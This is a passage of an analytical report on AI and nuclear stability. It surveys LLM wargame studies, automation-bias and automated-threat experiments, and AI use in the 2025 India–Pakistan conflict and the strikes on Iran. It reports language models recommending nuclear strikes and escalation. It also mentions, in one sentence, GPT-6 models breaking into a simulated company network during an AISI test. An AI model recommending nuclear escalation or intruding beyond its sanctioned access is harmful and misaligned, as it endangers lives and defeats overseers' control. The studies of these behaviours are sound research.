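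GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in the multiple-choice questions, yet it reached 450 in all of Payne's games with a deadline. One reason is that a long game offers many chances to escalate, while each question offers only one. Payne's games also rewarded escalation. The contrast suggests that a model has no fixed level of aggression that a single test could measure.

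Models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. A model chose the same option in all five runs for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Differences between countries may partly reflect their real policies. For example, models advising China sometimes mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

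The language a model reasons in can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) put nine models in charge of a nuclear power facing a rival without nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. None of these studies included the GPT-6 models that broke into AISI's simulated company network, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

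### From playing a leader to advising one

A game between AI models shows how the models behave, not how people would. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games should not be treated as substitutes for wargames with human players, which are meant to study human judgement. They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. The models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve at length, but says much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are absent from the training data.

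Fewer studies compare models with people. Payne cites one by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. People can also be aggressive in wargames. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups the ability to hack the enemy's nuclear command network. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many players used this ability, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack.

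But militaries are more likely to use AI to advise leaders than to replace them, so the effect depends on both the model and the person. Suppose a president would make a nuclear threat in 5% of crises, while a decision-support system would recommend one in 20%. If the president defers to the software a quarter of the time, he or she would make threats in 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75% of crises. If the software recommends a threat in only 1% of crises, the figure is 4%. Automation bias could therefore make a leader either more or less aggressive.

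In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries defer to AI. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some received advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

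If officials behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them trust it too much. The result also seems to conflict with Horowitz's three stages of trust, which begin with overconfidence, because the people who knew least about AI were reluctant to trust it. The conflict may not be real, since the experiment compared people with different amounts of knowledge and did not track how anyone's trust changed as they learned.

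Deciding whether to threaten nuclear war is also very different from identifying an aircraft, where there is a correct answer and participants can learn from their mistakes. A president would have no such answer to check against, and would probably hear from generals and diplomats as well as a machine. The experiments on people suggest that deference is a real risk, and those on models suggest that the advice may be bad, but they do not show how often a leader would accept bad advice in a nuclear crisis.

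### Nuclear threats backed by a machine

A government might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten its enemies. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal. In a game of chicken, where two cars drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer makes nuclear threats more believable in the same way.

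Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In another, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used them. Some participants read that people would control the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Unlike Perimeter, this system would not wait for a nuclear attack.

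Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the first study, they stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the later two, which made the difference between the threats less stark. Each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

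The first group of the public thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the automated threat than the human-controlled one. In that group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled threat. The second group also found the automated threat more credible, but the effect of automation on their willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant.

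The MPs responded differently.

| MPs' average answers | No explicit nuclear threat | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

They found the two nuclear threats about equally credible, but were about 9 percentage points (10 or 11 of the 117 respondents) less likely to support defying the automated one. The differences in credibility and accident risk were not statistically significant.

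Automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. But two threats with the same 39% chance of nuclear use are equally dangerous on average, so this explains the result only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself. Another suggestion is that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. The result could also be partly due to chance, since the study had only 117 participants.

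The experiment is good evidence that automation can change how people respond to a described threat, but weaker evidence that it would help a real government. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that its computer controlled the weapons and that nobody could switch it off. An MP answering a survey also faces no pressure from frightened constituents or from allies demanding that Britain keep its promise to defend Estonia.

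### Findings that bear on arms races

The results for deadlines, hacking, automation bias and automated threats mainly concern crisis stability. The 2024 simulations also concern arms-race stability. Rivera and colleagues found that their models tended to match one another's build-ups, so military and nuclear forces grew. But the researchers did not design the simulations to give any country a lead in AI, so this was an ordinary arms race rather than a complementary one.

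Jensen and colleagues asked models directly about arms control. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with agreements in about 70% of their answers, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56%. These refusals look less hostile when models have more options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and each time proposed conditional cooperation, as real negotiators probably would.

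Almost every model also advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build any. This is mildly reassuring about the spread of nuclear weapons, but a state with hundreds of warheads faces a different choice when it considers building more.

Payne's games offer some support for the logic of preventive war. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted. But the support is weak, because the models may only have been following an instruction, quoted in their explanations, that the opportunity "may not come again".

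The most useful finding about arms races comes from the first of Schwartz and Horowitz's studies, in which explicit nuclear threats made members of the British public more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to either effect. A state might therefore win a crisis with a nuclear threat but face a better-armed rival a few years later, whether or not the threat involved AI.

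A similar experiment could test for a complementary race. Researchers could tell some MPs that a rival's AI will soon be able to find British missile submarines, and tell others that the rival's new sonar will. They could ask both groups whether Britain should build more warheads, put missiles on land, or spend the money on quieter submarines. If the first group favoured new weapons much more strongly, that would be evidence that AI causes more alarm than other technologies that pose the same danger.

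## The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles, drones and artillery at each other for four days, and the Indian army used AI extensively. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting as the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil War of 1999. Both governments declared victory and made claims that outsiders cannot confirm, so parts of this account may change.

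### The four days

On 22 April 2025 terrorists killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended a treaty on sharing the water of the Indus, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

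Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Two of the sites, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, where India had not attacked since the war of 1971. India avoided Pakistani military targets to show restraint. This may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft, because India had done nothing to suppress Pakistan's air defences. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four.

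The fighting could have stopped there, since each side could claim some success. Instead, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India on each of the next two nights. India answered with drone attacks on air-defence radars, including one in Lahore, which it said matched Pakistan's attacks in kind and intensity. But Pakistan's military publicly denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw India's attacks as an unprovoked assault on their largest cities, and some complained privately that their government should already have hit back. Along the front line in Kashmir, shelling and gunfire killed more than 50 people.

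The United States at first kept its distance. Vice President J.D. Vance said on 8 May that the war was none of America's business. On 9 May he telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation, after American officials received what CNN called alarming intelligence. The content of that intelligence is still secret. Clary points out that the call came before the heaviest fighting, so that fighting can't have prompted it. The Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or perhaps changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

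That night Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India attacked at least eleven Pakistani military sites, including seven air bases and three radar stations. Satellite images show damage at most of the Pakistani bases and almost none at Indian ones.

By about 8 am in Pakistan on 10 May, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Rubio then called India's foreign minister, who reportedly insisted that any proposal come through the hotline between the two countries' directors of military operations. It is unclear whether that call came before or after Pakistan first tried the hotline. According to India's timeline, the Pakistani director first rang at 9:15 am, but his Indian counterpart did not pick up. The two spoke briefly at 1:15 pm and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 pm. Indian officials say the agreement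 was bilateral and President Donald Trump had no role in it. Clary thinks the United States played a major part, although it was an imperfect messenger between the two sides.

### What the Indian army used AI for

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, which India calls Operation Sindoor. In October 2025 he told reporters how the army had used AI. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army combined about 23 applications into a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. It used AI to merge data from many sensors, and small language models to help collate and analyse it. The tools also assessed threats, reviewed the previous three hours' events, and produced heat maps that helped the joint control centre decide where to send resources.

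Another application forecast the weather up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, so artillery crews could allow for the wind when firing at long range. All of these are decision-support systems, and Sahni said humans stayed in the loop throughout. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that AI shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figure for the time saved.

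AI's part in India's air defence is also uncertain. The Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* calls the army's Akashteer system, which links radars and weapons, fully automated and AI-enabled. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) credits the same system with helping to defeat volleys of drones, at one point more than 600 together, but does not mention AI. It emphasises the links between army and air force networks, and old anti-aircraft guns fitted with new sights and ammunition. Both accounts may be right. A network can pass a radar track to a gun crew in seconds without machine learning, and India has not published enough to separate AI's contribution from the network's.

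Much less is known about Pakistan. Its officers attributed their success against Indian jets on 7 May to better awareness of the situation and to earlier work on radio and radar signals. Some outside observers suspect that Pakistan had connected its ground and airborne sensors to its fighters particularly well, though neither explanation requires AI.

General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, later argued that good information had helped to control the fighting. He said in NDTV's *Dominated Escalation Matrix On All 4 Days* that India "dominated the escalation matrix" because it knew what it had hit and what was happening on both sides of the border. His account is the best argument that AI made the crisis safer. An attacker that knows its strikes have succeeded has less reason to repeat them, and India did stop after 10 May.

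Good information may have made it easier for India to stop, but Pakistan also stopped, and it seems to have known far less. Clary notes that the crucial conversations with Rubio came before Pakistan could have assessed most of the damage it had done. He also doubts that either side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate.

### The 94% claim

Sahni's best-known claim, that AI achieved 94% accuracy, concerns electronic intelligence software that the army trained on 26 years of data about Pakistani radio emissions. The data covered each piece of equipment's frequencies, movements and unit. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the army combined this model with live data to work out where a particular gun or missile unit would be on the border. The Tribune and ThePrint quote Sahni as saying 94%, while Rediff quotes him as saying "over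 90 per cent".

The figure therefore describes how accurately the army located equipment, not how often it hit its targets. The Tribune's headline for the same briefing, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, presents it as a hit rate. Even a perfectly located gun can survive if the shell misses or the crew drives away. The press reports also omit how many locations the army checked, how it checked them, and how close an estimate had to be to count as correct.

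The figure also depends on which units the army counted. Software trained on radio emissions finds equipment that transmits. If Pakistan had 100 missile units near the border and 60 of them used their radios or radars, software that located 94% of those 60 would find about 56. The army could truthfully report 94% accuracy even though the software had missed about 44 of the 100 units.

For these reasons the claim is poor evidence that India could find Pakistan's nuclear missiles. The crews of conventional guns near a border have to communicate and fire, while the crew of a nuclear launcher can stay silent and move to a site it has never used in peacetime. Even if the 94% applied to nuclear launchers, six in every hundred would escape on average.

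### Whether AI guided the BrahMos missiles

Su and colleagues write in their 2025 report for SIPRI that the BrahMos missiles India fired in May had AI-based guidance and target recognition. The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Their source is *Crisis by Confusion*, an August 2025 blog post by Zahir Kazmi for the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), a Pakistani institute. Kazmi is a retired brigadier who advises the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning.

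Kazmi mostly makes a weaker claim. He writes that India is "reportedly" exploring upgrades such as automated target recognition and better route planning, and he considers what would follow if similar software were already in the missile. He mentions "AI-enhanced guidance", as though the missile already had it, only in his conclusion. He names no test, contract or Indian official to support this.

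The BrahMos does not need AI to hit an air base. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, it finds targets on land with satellite positioning and an inertial system, which works out the missile's position from its own movements. A radar seeker guides the final approach. BrahMos Aerospace's *Brahmos Missile* describes it as "fire and forget", meaning nobody has to steer it after launch. A missile can do this by flying to coordinates entered beforehand, which works against a runway because runways do not move.

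India may have secretly upgraded some missiles, or used AI to choose targets and plan routes. But there is currently very little evidence that AI guided the missiles themselves.

### Nur Khan and the 30 to 45 seconds

At about 2:30 am on 10 May, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi. The explosions woke people in Islamabad, the capital. The Strategic Plans Division has its offices in the same large military area, more than a kilometre from the base.

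Clary does not think the strike amounted to an attack on nuclear command. He reads it as a political signal, since India knew how close the base was to Pakistan's leaders. It is unclear whether Pakistan understood it that way. Indian media reported that India had intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command system. This is weak evidence because it comes from one side's intelligence. Such a worry would still have been reasonable, given the entanglement of conventional and nuclear sites.

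In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025) attributes the remark to a video on the social network X. Sanaullah is a politician and had an interest in making India look reckless, but a simple calculation suggests that his figure is plausible.

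A radar on the ground cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The range of speeds that CSIS gives for the BrahMos includes 0.8 kilometres a second, and BrahMos Aerospace says the missile flies about three times as fast as existing subsonic cruise missiles.

| Missile's height | Distance at which radar can first see it | Warning at 0.8 km per second | Warning at a third of that speed |
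|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 31 km | 39 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 50 metres | 48 km | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 15 km | 290 km (the launch point) | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

The first row is close to what Sanaullah said. The missile's real path is not public, and the ground around Rawalpindi is not flat, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, speed and low flight are enough to cut the warning to under a minute. The short distance between the two countries also limits the warning to minutes, even when radar tracks the missile from launch.

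AI could have saved the radar crew a few seconds of analysis, but not told them whether the missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because the same type of missile looks alike on radar with either. At best, software could have guessed from context, such as the number of missiles and where they were heading. An airborne radar would help more, because it can detect low-flying missiles from much further away.

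It is also disputed whether the BrahMos had a nuclear version. India classifies the missile as conventional. Kazmi argues that it could carry a compact nuclear warhead, and says that India has assigned at least 42 of the aircraft that launch it to the command in charge of its nuclear forces. If he is right, India could reduce the ambiguity by moving those aircraft to a different command.

Pakistan would have had to decide within the 45 seconds only if it had planned to launch before the missile landed. One BrahMos could not have destroyed an arsenal of 170 warheads, so Pakistan could wait for the explosion. It had waited in March 2022, when a BrahMos crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in what India called an accident, and it responded with a diplomatic protest and a call for an investigation. By 10 May 2025 Pakistan had apparently recovered debris from conventional BrahMos missiles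 that India had fired three days earlier, so it had good reason to expect another conventional one.

Pakistan would find it much harder to wait if dozens of missiles were heading for its bases and command centres at once, because the government might lose the ability to order a reply. Su and colleagues think the short warning gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its nuclear-related responses with AI. That would fit Michael Horowitz's prediction that vulnerable states will take more risks with automation. But Pakistan would be reacting to fast missiles and short distances, and hardly at all to a rival's lead in AI. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* likewise predicts that the risk of miscalculation will grow as supersonic and hypersonic missiles spread.

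### AI fakes and official falsehoods

AI-generated stories of destroyed targets and captured territory reached mainstream news channels in both countries. Wan (2026) warns in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that such disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict, and possibly led to a direct nuclear confrontation. Wan also co-wrote the SIPRI report that described the BrahMos as AI-guided.

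The clearest known effect is on the Indian military's workload. Chauhan said that the armed forces spent 15% of their time during the four-day conflict countering fake news, according to a Times of India report that Wan cites. Wan warns about what might have happened, but there is no public evidence that a fake video caused either government to order a strike or delay a ceasefire.

Some of the most important falsehoods came from officials and did not require AI. Pakistan's denial that it had sent drones made India's response look like fresh aggression to the Pakistani public. At about 1:45 am on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed inside India, five of them on Amritsar. Clary finds no evidence of this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, which began around the same time, or misread signs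 of a coming Indian attack.

The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. It spread through false reports of radiation leaks and videos of uncertain origin, at least one of which was old footage from another conflict. The Indian air force denied hitting the site. Pakistan's government could easily check the rumour because the alleged target was on its own territory.

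A convincing fake about the other side's preparations would be harder to disprove. If a video appeared to show Indian crews fitting nuclear warheads to missiles, Pakistan could not send someone to look. It would have to rely on its own intelligence or ask a country with better satellites, and it might have to decide how to respond before it had an answer. AI makes such a video cheaper to produce, but its effect would depend on how much leaders trust what they see online.

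### How close the conflict came to nuclear use

Trump said after the ceasefire that the United States had stopped what could have been a bad nuclear war. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper on nuclear threats contrasts this with other Carnegie papers by Indian and Pakistani analysts, who concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Clary also finds that open nuclear signalling was more limited than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

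One apparent exception came at 7:30 am on 10 May, when Reuters reported that, according to Pakistan's military, the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Clary thinks Pakistani leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. He also thinks the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir. If so, it may have worked as a signal to Washington even if India did not take it as a threat.

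Wan's warning and the Carnegie finding are compatible, because a war can turn nuclear without anyone threatening to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 did not involve a threat either. If Pakistan had mistaken a conventional BrahMos missile for a nuclear one, the absence of threats would have done little to reduce the danger.

But the Carnegie finding is about what the two sides did and believed, while Wan describes events that did not happen. On the public evidence, neither government seems to have come near a decision to use nuclear weapons. The main reason for doubt is the American intelligence of 9 May. If it showed that Pakistan was preparing nuclear forces, the danger was greater than either government has admitted.

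Others worry more about what the two countries learned. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, argues that deterrence did not collapse, but that India now tests the lower levels of escalation on the assumption that Pakistan will absorb the punishment. Indian commanders have said similar things. Chauhan said in July 2025 that there was room to expand conventional operations further. General Upendra Dwivedi, the army chief, said that the operation had punctured an assumption about Pakistan's "nuclear blackmail", according to Hindustan Times' *Operation Sindoor showcased military precision, struck deep*.

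Pakistan may have drawn a related lesson. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the country's commemorations in May 2026 played down nuclear weapons, partly because the conflict had exposed their limits.

If India believes it can safely hit harder next time, AI may be part of the reason. Indian commanders credit their superior information for the outcome, and Sahni's 94% figure makes that information sound very reliable. Their confidence could become the overconfidence that Horowitz expects in the early stages of a new technology. The software seemed to work well, but a four-day conflict is a small sample, and Pakistan will know more about the software next time.

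### What each side has built since

Both countries have been buying weapons and starting new programmes since the ceasefire. What they bought and why matters for the argument that a lead in AI can set off a nuclear build-up.

Days after the fighting, India approved emergency purchases worth up to 40,000 crore rupees (about $4.8 billion), mainly to refill its stocks, according to Carnegie's *Military Lessons*. Financial Express cites a 2022 government report that put AI spending at 100 crore rupees a year for each of the three services, or about $36 million in total, which is less than 1% of the emergency purchases. The AI figure probably leaves out AI inside larger weapons programmes. Samir Kamat, head of India's defence research organisation, DRDO, said in LatestLY's *New Hypersonic Missile To Be Gamechanger for Indian Defence Forces* that technologies including AI would go into any system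 DRDO develops.

India has given several reasons for wanting military AI. Sahni said the army's tools were not aimed at any particular country and would serve on all of India's borders, which include the one with China. He also announced a military language model that he expected to be ready within six months. Dwivedi's reason was more competitive. He said the leader in technology sets the terms while the follower "pays the price". According to South Asian Voices' *Next Gen Air Warfare in South Asia* (2026), India was already pursuing AI-enabled surveillance in the months before the conflict.

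From Pakistan's side, Mirza and Mujahid (2025) argue that India leads an AI arms race in South Asia and forces Pakistan to follow. If they are right, this is an ordinary race rather than a complementary one. Pakistan might be able to catch up by getting military AI from China, which already supplies most of its imported weapons.

Pakistan's other reported purchases also mostly match what India used against it. According to press reports collected by DRDO, Pakistan wants 2,000 Yiha attack drones from Turkey and longer-range PL-17 air-to-air missiles from China, while India is developing a BrahMos with a range of 800 kilometres. These reports rely on unnamed people and come through an Indian defence agency, so they may exaggerate Pakistan's plans. Carnegie mentions similar reports that Pakistan is seeking Chinese stealth fighters, air defences and KJ-500 early-warning radar aircraft. The KJ-500s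 could give Pakistan more time to react to a low-flying missile than faster software would.

On 13 August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force, which he said would strengthen Pakistan's combat capability. Kazmi argues that the force should also reduce the risk that India mistakes a conventional launch for a nuclear one, because it puts conventional missiles under a separate command from nuclear ones. That would help crisis stability if India believed the commands were separate. But Indian radar operators cannot see which command fired a missile, and would face the same problem that Sanaullah described. A larger conventional force could also make Pakistan more willing to use missiles early in the next conflict, especially since the few it fired in May 2025 seem to have done little damage.

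Pakistan's work on multiple-warhead missiles is the nearest thing to a complementary race. Su and colleagues say this work is partly a response to Indian missile defences that incorporate AI, but one of the two articles they cite dates from March 2024, more than a year before the conflict. As with Golden Dome, the defences would be a reason to add warheads even without AI.

The published warhead counts do not show a sudden change either. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s at the same growth rate. SIPRI's estimate for the start of 2026 was still 170. These figures are rough, and a decision in 2025 to speed up production might not affect them for years.

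India has reportedly been negotiating with Russia for long-range early-warning radars. Su and colleagues do not give India's motive or link the radars to AI. The radars might make India's leaders calmer by giving them more time to assess an attack, or they might let India launch on warning. They would also be useful in a conventional war, now that Pakistan has fired ballistic missiles at Indian bases.

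Timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused much of this. Sahni revealed the 94% figure nearly eight weeks after Pakistan announced its rocket force, so Pakistan can't have been responding to his claim. Pakistan could have noticed during the fighting that India was finding its guns unusually quickly, but building more nuclear missiles would be an expensive way to solve that problem. Its crews could instead transmit less often, or send false signals from empty trucks to mislead the software. Pakistan would have good reason to keep such changes secret, and they would not appear in any count of warheads.

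## Strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 and on Russian bombers in 2025

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its wars with Israel and the United States are only indirect evidence of how nuclear powers would treat one another. They are better evidence of what an AI-aided conventional attack can do to mobile missile launchers, buried bases and a chain of command, all of which nuclear powers also depend on. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in before the fighting stopped twelve days later. Both attacked again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April broke down in July, and the war was continuing in early December. Unlike the attacks on Iran, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 hit part of a nuclear force.

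### Spies, drones and software in June 2025

Israel opened the June 2025 war with small explosive drones that its commandos had reportedly hidden inside Iran months earlier. According to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, the drones hit radars and communications minutes before more than 200 fighter aircraft attacked. Ynet's *In suitcases and trucks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Israel smuggled in parts for hundreds of drones and used some of the drones to destroy dozens of missiles before Iran could launch them.

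The opening attacks killed Iran's three most senior military officers, the commander of its missile forces and several scientists. Four days later Israel killed Ali Shadmani, who had just taken over from one of the dead officers. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) notes that Israel deliberately spared the political leadership and lost no crewed aircraft in the war.

Israel severely damaged Natanz, Iran's largest uranium-enrichment site, and the United States then dropped a bunker-busting bomb there, according to CFR's *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. The extent of the damage to the nuclear programme is disputed. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment was more doubtful about the damage, and the White House called it "flat-out wrong". Fortune (2025) reported that satellites had photographed trucks and bulldozers days before the American strikes, which led some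 experts to suspect that Iran had moved its enriched uranium.

Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) gives the best public account of AI's role, drawing on ten current and former Israeli officials who spoke to the Associated Press. An intelligence officer who helped choose targets said AI sifted quickly through the data Israel had collected. His own task was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. Another official said spies had helped identify nuclear scientists and members of the Revolutionary Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles. Agents also placed weapons near Iranian air defences. None of the officials credited AI with finding missile launchers.

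Some of this cannot be verified, and Israel has reasons to keep its best methods secret. But the Mossad and the military had at least three years to prepare, so analysts could probably have compiled much of the target list without AI, though more slowly. Israel had no similar substitute for the agents or the aircraft.

### The hunt for mobile launchers

Air forces had a poor record of finding mobile launchers before 2025. According to CEPA, results were limited in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to hit launchers on a large scale. That makes it the closest real test of whether an attacker could find a nuclear power's mobile missiles.

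Iran kept many launchers in mountain tunnels. A participant in Israel's hunt for them told JNS that trucks fired only minutes after emerging (*Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers*). Crews also hid launchers in barns and thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026). In June 2025 Israel kept armed drones over the relevant parts of Iran at all times, and FPRI reports that they sometimes hit a launcher shortly before it could fire.

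Estimates of Iran's launcher losses in that war differ. On 16 June Israel's military spokesman said that its forces had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of the total, according to Janes. That implies Iran started with about 360. Fox News' *Iran says it can strike the US and Israel for two years* says Iran started with 500 to 600 and had 150 to 200 left by the end. Any percentage is uncertain because the two accounts disagree about how many launchers Iran had before the war.

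The fall in Iranian fire is easier to measure. In 2025 it dropped from about 100 missiles on the first day to five on the ninth, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2026 Iran fired about 80 missiles at Israel on the first day, 60 on the second and 30 on the third, then 10 to 20 a day for weeks, according to This Is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion’s Impact*. Iran also fired heavily at the Gulf states.

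A steep fall in missile fire is weaker evidence than it looks that an attacker could stop a nuclear launch. Suppose every surviving launcher comes out once a day, and the attacker destroys 20% of them before they can fire. By the eleventh day, fire would be down 89%, about as much as American officials claimed in March 2026, yet 80% of the launchers would have fired on the first day. Cicurel (2026), in *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, reports a faster fall in 2025, of 82% over the first five days. On the same assumptions, the attacker would have to destroy about 35% of the launchers each day to produce that fall, and 65% would still have fired on the first day. Losses add up among conventional launchers because they have to come out repeatedly, whereas a nuclear launcher may need to fire only once.

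The first day of the 2026 war is the best guide to whether a country could launch a second strike after being attacked. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and Israel hit more than 750. The strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran still fired about 80 missiles at Israel that day, and over the following weeks at least 16 warheads hit populated areas. If a few of those had been nuclear, the result would have been a catastrophe for Israel. Killing the leader might do more to stop a nuclear reply than a conventional one, since governments usually keep tighter control over nuclear weapons. But a government that has seen such an attack may be more tempted to let its commanders fire without further orders.

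Missile fire can also decline for reasons other than lost launchers. CSIS suggests that the killing of leaders disrupted Iran's command, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles and launchers. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, notes that missile attacks on Israel never stopped completely. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that the number of launchers had barely changed after another week of intensive strikes.

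### Destroyed launchers and buried ones

Estimates of how many launchers Iran lost in 2026 depend heavily on whether launchers trapped underground count as lost. According to CNN's sources in Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues' *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Israel did not count buried launchers as surviving, while the American total of surviving launchers may have included them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) describes a later estimate, made after Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores.

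| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | State of Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the war | United States and Israel | 75% destroyed | Armstrong |
| 12 March | Israel | About two-thirds destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| Mid-March | Israel | 70% disabled | CSIS |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | Britzky and colleagues |
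| Early May | US official | About 75% of the pre-war number | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

If Iran began with about 470 launchers, as Israel estimated, the two April figures differ by roughly 120 to 140 launchers. Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes* reports that Iran dug out about 100 launchers in the days after the April ceasefire, so buried launchers probably account for most of the gap.

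Many of the early "losses" were thus launchers that the attackers had sealed in tunnels without locating. To seal a tunnel, an attacker needs to know where the entrance is, but not which launchers are inside. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose to block entrances partly because it had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. If the May estimate is right and Iran built no new launchers, the campaign had permanently removed only about a quarter of Iran's launchers.

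Trapping launchers in tunnels could still be useful in a nuclear first strike, because it would give the attacker time to hit the tunnels again, perhaps with nuclear weapons. But deterrence does not require a quick reply, since a missile that a crew digs out two weeks later can still destroy a city.

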